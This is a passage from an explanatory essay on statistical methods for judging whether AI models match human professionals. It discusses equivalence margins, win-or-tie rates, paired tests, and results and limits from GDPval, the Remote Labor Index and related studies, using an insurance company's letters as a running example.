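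An evaluator who wants to claim parity first has to decide how large a difference would matter. If the insurance company receives 1,000 letters a month and can tolerate up to 40 more going to the wrong department, its margin is 4 percentage points. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. A non-inferiority test checks only whether they rule out the model being worse by more than the margin.

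The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The table shows an example in which staff sort 90% of letters correctly and the model sorts 88% correctly, each on its own random set.

| | 400 letters per side | 4,000 letters per side |
|---|---|---|
| Model minus staff, 95% interval | −6.3 to +2.3 points | −3.4 to −0.6 points |
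| Is the difference significant? | No | Yes |
| Model minus staff, 90% interval | −5.6 to +1.6 points | −3.2 to −0.8 points |
| Is the gap shown to be under 4 points? | No | Yes |

With 400 letters, the company can't show that the model is worse than its staff or that it is good enough. The model fails the non-inferiority test because it could plausibly be 5.6 points worse. The company needs more data to settle either question. With 4,000 letters, it learns that its staff are better, but by less than it had said would matter.

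The company has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise it could look at the −5.6, choose a margin of 6 and declare the model equivalent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting evaluations, asks researchers to disclose which hypotheses and analyses they specified in advance, how they handled multiple comparisons and how they chose the sample size.

Hartmann used a margin of 2 percentage points to test whether the best model was worse than people at recognising "they" when it meant one particular person, reasoning that a smaller difference would hardly matter in an assistant's work. That margin was strict for such a small test. Only about 58 comments used "they" this way, so each was worth 1.7 points, and a model that was just as good as people would probably have failed the test.

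*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead bases the margin on how much agreement varies between groups of annotators, the people who label data. It multiplies that variation by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. This holds the model to a standard that people actually meet, but careless annotators would widen the margin and make equivalence easier to show. A margin based on the cost of mistakes, like the insurance company's, avoids this problem.

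Equivalence is also the wrong test if the model may be better than people. In a simulation in *AltRA-Test* (2026), a model that was better than the human annotators passed a non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time. With only the test changed to equivalence, it passed 3.0% of the time, because it differed from people. The equivalence test also needed substantially more items. A company that wants to replace an annotator should test for non-inferiority. An equivalence test is more useful to a researcher who wants a model to imitate people, including their mistakes.

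### Wins, ties and losses

Pairwise comparisons can make a model look equal or superior without any statistical test. Suppose judges prefer the model's letter in 40% of comparisons, call a tie in 30% and prefer the staff member's letter in 30%. The win-or-tie rates are

model: 40% + 30% = 70%

staff: 30% + 30% = 60%.

"The model matches or beats staff 70% of the time" and "staff match or beat the model 60% of the time" are both true. The percentages add up to 130% because each tie counts for both sides, and a reader who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression.

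When two sides are equally good, each has a win-or-tie rate of 50% plus half the share of ties. If 30% of comparisons are ties, for example, each side wins 35% and has a win-or-tie rate of 65%. The headline rates from OpenAI's GDPval also need to be read with the share of ties in mind.

Besides the separate shares of wins, ties and losses, evaluators should report the difference between wins and losses and its confidence interval. In the first example, the difference is +10 points. If it came from 200 independent comparisons, its standard error is

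√((0.40 + 0.30 − 0.10²) / 200) = 0.059,

which gives an interval of about −2 to +22 points. The 70% sounds like a clear victory, but the data don't rule out an even match or a slight advantage for staff. To show that the model is good enough, the company could set a margin for this difference too.

### Testing both sides on the same items

Evaluators can often get a more precise result from fewer items by giving people and the model the same items. In this paired design, they calculate the difference between the two scores on each item and then average the differences. A hard item tends to lower both scores, so it has less effect on the gap between them.

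In the example of people scoring 90% and a model scoring 92%, suppose their results on individual items have a correlation of 0.5:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| **Model wrong** | 3.1% | 4.9% |

The model's two-point lead comes entirely from the 8.2% of items that only one side gets right. Pairing the results by item reduces the number of items needed for 80% power from about 3,200 per side to about 1,600 that both sides answer. Pairing would not improve precision if the correlation between the two sides' results were zero.

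Miller recommends paired analysis for comparing two models and calculates how many items are needed to detect a 3-point gap when answers can earn partial marks and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller gives 969 items, but the same assumptions imply about 730, because that correlation halves the variance in this case instead of reducing it by a third.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses paired tests to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. It compares the model with each annotator on the same items, making some allowance for the model's lower cost. The model can replace the annotators if it has a statistically significant advantage over at least half of them. A small test therefore makes it harder for the model to qualify, whereas it makes parity easier to claim when parity means failing to find a difference.

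When people can answer only some of a benchmark's items, evaluators can still make a paired comparison by choosing those items at random and reporting the model's score on them as well as on the full set. If several people answer each item, their average score on it can serve as the human result. Pairing accounts for differences between items but not between people, so if only three people took the test, their scores are still an uncertain guide to how other people would do, however many items they answered.

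## From a test result to performance at work

Suppose the insurance company has run a fair, blinded test, and its specialists judged the model's refusal letters to be as good as the ones staff wrote. In the test, the model received a complete claim file, wrote one letter and stopped. At work, a claims handler may find that the repair estimate is missing, phone the garage, ask a colleague whether an exclusion applies, and rewrite the letter after a manager objects. Giving the wrong appeal deadline lost the model at most one comparison in the test, but at work the same mistake could lead a customer to miss the deadline and lose the right to appeal.

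These differences mostly make a test easier than the job. In the medical-advice experiment, for example, models did much worse when they had to rely on what members of the public told them. But tests can also understate how useful a model is, because they often leave out its speed and low cost, and the chance to try again or have a person fix a flawed draft.

### GDPval

OpenAI built the *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well models do work that people are paid for. The team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, editors and shipping clerks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation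 firm has to turn two field reports on an insurance claim into a single PDF. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

Each task consists of a request, any files it requires and a finished piece of work by a professional. The person who wrote the request also supplied that work, which gives the human side an advantage, as in the EuroExec benchmark.

The published results cover 220 of the tasks. Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled human and AI versions, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

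Two expert graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one called a tie. Picking winners at random would produce 50% agreement, so the experts shared a standard but often applied it differently. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It was less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it was an OpenAI model and favoured their style.

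| Model | Reported | Wins or ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | By February 2026 | 74% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In less than a year, the best model went from losing most comparisons to losing about one in seven. The exact order of the leading models is less certain, because GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% and a gap of two points on 220 tasks could easily be due to chance.

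The combined rate also hides how many comparisons were ties. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, give separate figures for two versions of GPT-5.2. The Pro version won 60% and tied 14%, while the other won 50% and tied 21%. Their combined rates of 74% and 71% are close, but the Pro version's wins exceeded its losses by 34 points and the other's by 21.

### Newer results and unseen tasks

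OpenAI has since stopped including this comparison with people in its launch tables. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported scores from GDPval-AA, an outside version of the test in which a model judges work by other models, with no human work included. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,493.7. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual scale a gap of 254 points implies that Sol should win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. They don't measure how often either model matches a professional. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, leave out GDPval and report other tests of professional work.

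Newer models may also do better on the 220 public tasks than on similar tasks they haven't seen. Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks, compared five models on the public tasks and on its own extended version.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
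| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks and highest on Mercor's. Contamination or harder tasks could explain why scores were lower on Mercor's tasks, but harder tasks alone wouldn't easily explain why one model's score fell half as much as another's.

### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval's requests contain nearly everything the model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues tested shorter versions, averaging 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find a figure or how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Experts did rate 89% of the original requests as well specified by the standards of real work. But people at work can ask questions about an unclear request, which GDPval doesn't allow. It also excludes tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own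 software, conversations with others or extensive unwritten knowledge.

The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Some of the models' weaknesses were easy to fix. GPT-5 often lost because of formatting, so the researchers told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before finishing. It then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The original score had therefore understated what the model could do with better instructions.

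The formatting problem is also a reason to score text separately. GDPval's tasks require spreadsheets, slides, audio, video and design files as well as prose. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, partly because its layouts looked better, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. An employer who wants letters could pick the wrong model from the overall ranking. Even separate scores don't isolate the effect of format, because the text tasks and the slide decks come from different occupations.

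A win rate also gives every loss the same weight. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at work by GPT-5 that had lost. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", 23% said that GPT-5's version was better, and 29% called it bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% were catastrophic, a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons outright, it lost at most 61%, so catastrophic losses made up less than 2% of its work. The experts didn't rate the human versions this way, so we can't tell whether people made such mistakes less often.

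Rare mistakes can decide whether a model is worth using. Suppose a model saves the insurance company $10 per letter, or $10,000 on 1,000 letters. Staff make a disastrous mistake in 2 letters per 1,000 and the model in 10, and each mistake costs $2,000. The model's eight extra mistakes cost $16,000, so the company loses $6,000 overall, even if customers prefer most of the model's letters. A test with 220 letters is too small to rule out such a loss, because a model that made no disastrous mistakes in the test could plausibly make them in up to 1.4% of letters.

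### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from 23 fields, all taken from completed freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Evaluators compare the model's finished project with the one the freelancer delivered, judging as a reasonable client would. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

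When the index came out in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models. Fable 5 scored 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects), Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% (20 projects) and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% (15 projects). The newsletter *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) quotes 16.1% for Fable 5 from the same update.

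GPT-5.5 therefore matched or beat people in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but in 6.3% of projects here. Both figures can be right because the benchmarks test different work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, based on their work | Freelancers had completed them for clients |
| Typical work | Research, writing and office documents | 3D models, animation, design and audio |
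| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Human comparison | Work by experienced professionals | The freelancer's own project |

The type of work probably matters most. Brand and Burnham explain that the index favours projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, and models are weaker at these than at text. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was misshapen and had no surface detail, so a client could not have used it to change the tiles.

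A project can also fail because of one bad part. If a job has ten parts and a model does each acceptably 85% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be acceptable only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Many GDPval tasks also have several parts, but freelance projects often combine several kinds of file that must fit together.

Task length alone is a less convincing explanation. Models won less often on longer tasks on GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate was flat or slightly higher on tasks that had taken the freelancer longer. Current models can write a large program quickly and still fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

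Better test conditions probably account for some of the improvement since 2025. According to Brand and Burnham, the first models had only an hour and little of the software they needed. Newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. If it had spent the full budget every time, its 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 acceptable projects. Clients had paid freelancers an average of about $600 per project. The true cost was lower, since the developers set the budget so that most projects would finish within it, but someone would still have to pick out the 38 acceptable projects from the 240 attempts.

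A model can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched people's overall verdict on four earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but a company that used its pass rate to estimate how many projects it could hand over would get a number that was far too high.

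GDPval's text tasks are closer to the letters the insurance company needs. The Remote Labor Index is the better warning for a company that plans to give AI an entire design project and use the result as is.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

A model's work can also look good when people read it and disappoint when they use it. Two studies of research ideas show this.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed human and AI proposals without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Reviewers thought the AI proposals slightly less feasible.

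A proposal contains a plan but no results, so reviewers had to guess whether the plan would work. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each of them an idea from one of the two sources to carry out. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

The AI ideas' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores between proposal and finished project. The AI ideas lost their original lead, and on many measures the human ideas finished ahead. The final ranking is uncertain because there were only 43 projects. The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is better evidence because it compares each idea with its own earlier scores. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may produce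 ideas whose scores fall less.

In the first study, expert readers found the model's proposals more novel than those written by experts. That result alone would naturally have suggested that the model had better ideas, but a laboratory choosing what to spend 100 hours on needs to know how the projects turn out. The insurance company has the same problem on a smaller scale. After its specialists have approved a letter, it could send the staff and AI versions to randomly chosen customers and count how many in each group phone to ask what the letter means.

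### Speed, cost and review

Even a model that loses most comparisons may be worth trying if it works quickly and someone checks the result. On GDPval's 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes per task and GPT-5 needed about 4.5, making it about 90 times as fast. But that figure doesn't account for the quality of the work or the time needed to check it.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what would happen if an expert had the model try once, reviewed the result and did the whole task personally if it wasn't good enough. The expected time is

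*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the model's chance of success and *H* the expert's time to do the task alone. Graders took 109 minutes on average, and GPT-5 beat the human version 39% of the time, so

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The same method cuts the cost by a factor of 1.18, whereas directly comparing GPT-5's cost with the expert's pay gives a factor of 474.

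| Model | Win rate | Speed of the model alone | Speed with one try and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table, but using it would slow experts down because they would spend more time reviewing bad work than they would save on good work. With these review times, a model has to succeed in more than about 28% of cases to save any time.

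Newer models should save more time. If an expert could accept 84.9% of a model's work, which is GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, and each step took as long as before, the task would take about 175 minutes, 2.3 times as fast as working alone. Even with a model that never failed, reviewing its output would still take 109 minutes and the work would be only 3.6 times as fast, so beyond a certain point, faster review helps more than a better model.

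These are calculations, unlike Noy and Zhang's experiment, which timed people as they worked. Some of the assumptions make the model look less useful than it is. The formula counts a tie as a failure and assumes the expert then starts again from scratch, although many losing drafts were usable and others might need only a small correction. A grader also has to read at least two versions, while a reviewer at work reads one. The formula also leaves out the review that human work often gets.

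Other assumptions favour the model. The formula assumes the expert recognises every bad result, although two graders often disagreed about the same work. It also leaves out the harm done by a serious mistake that goes unnoticed. The times are uncertain because experts estimated how long their own tasks had taken. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the one-try speed-up from 1.12 to about 1.24.

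If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 until it succeeds, the estimated speed-up rises to 1.39. This assumes that every attempt at a task has the same 39% chance of success. Some tasks may be beyond the model, and then each attempt only adds another review. But the expert can also explain what went wrong, which should improve the next attempt. Only a trial with real users can show which effect is larger.

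### When the professional also uses AI

Many professionals now use AI themselves, so work by unaided experts may be an outdated baseline. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 220 public GDPval tasks. It compared work by GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, with work by an expert without AI and work by a different expert who used Claude.

GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts about half as often as it did the unaided ones. The assisted experts also seemed to work faster, by about 23% on average, although the data are consistent with no time saving. Replacing assisted experts with the model would therefore save less time than replacing unaided ones, and the model would have to do better work to match them.

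Zeinali and colleagues estimated time savings by counting the expert's time minus the model's whenever the model won or tied. They weighted each occupation by its importance to the US economy. GLM 5.2 saved 1.64 hours per task compared with unaided experts, but 0.58 hours, or 65% less, compared with AI-assisted experts. A company whose staff already use AI could therefore greatly overestimate the gain from full automation if it relied on the usual baseline of unaided experts.

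Neither estimate includes the time needed to review the model's work. The larger saving, 1.64 hours (about 98 minutes), is less than the 109 minutes that GDPval's graders typically took. If checking every result took that long, the saving would disappear.

The researchers also ran GLM 5.2 four times on each task, which shows how much the value of its work depends on whether a user needs one good result or consistent ones. The table gives the average value per task. Work counts only if the model wins or ties often enough, and the value of that work is the expert's time multiplied by the typical wage for the occupation.

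| Wins or ties in four attempts | Against unaided experts | Against assisted experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | $93.42 | $35.11 |
| At least two | $81.58 | $27.70 |
| At least three | $71.53 | $7.71 |
| All four | $57.12 | $3.48 |

Four attempts cost $7.92 in computing, which is cheap even by the assisted experts' standard if a person can pick out a good version. If the company needs every attempt to be as good as an assisted expert's work, the computing costs more than the work is worth. The first row fits an editor who reads four drafts and keeps the best, while the last row is closer to the case of a company that sends letters without reading them.

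The main weakness of this comparison is its judge, a small Google model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), about as often as GDPval's experts agreed with one another, but the small sample leaves a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The judge might also rate the assisted experts' work too highly because some of it reads like AI text, which would make those experts look harder to match than they are. Having people grade a random sample of both comparisons would test for this. The assisted experts used Claude through an ordinary chat window, so people with better tools or more practice might set a higher standard.
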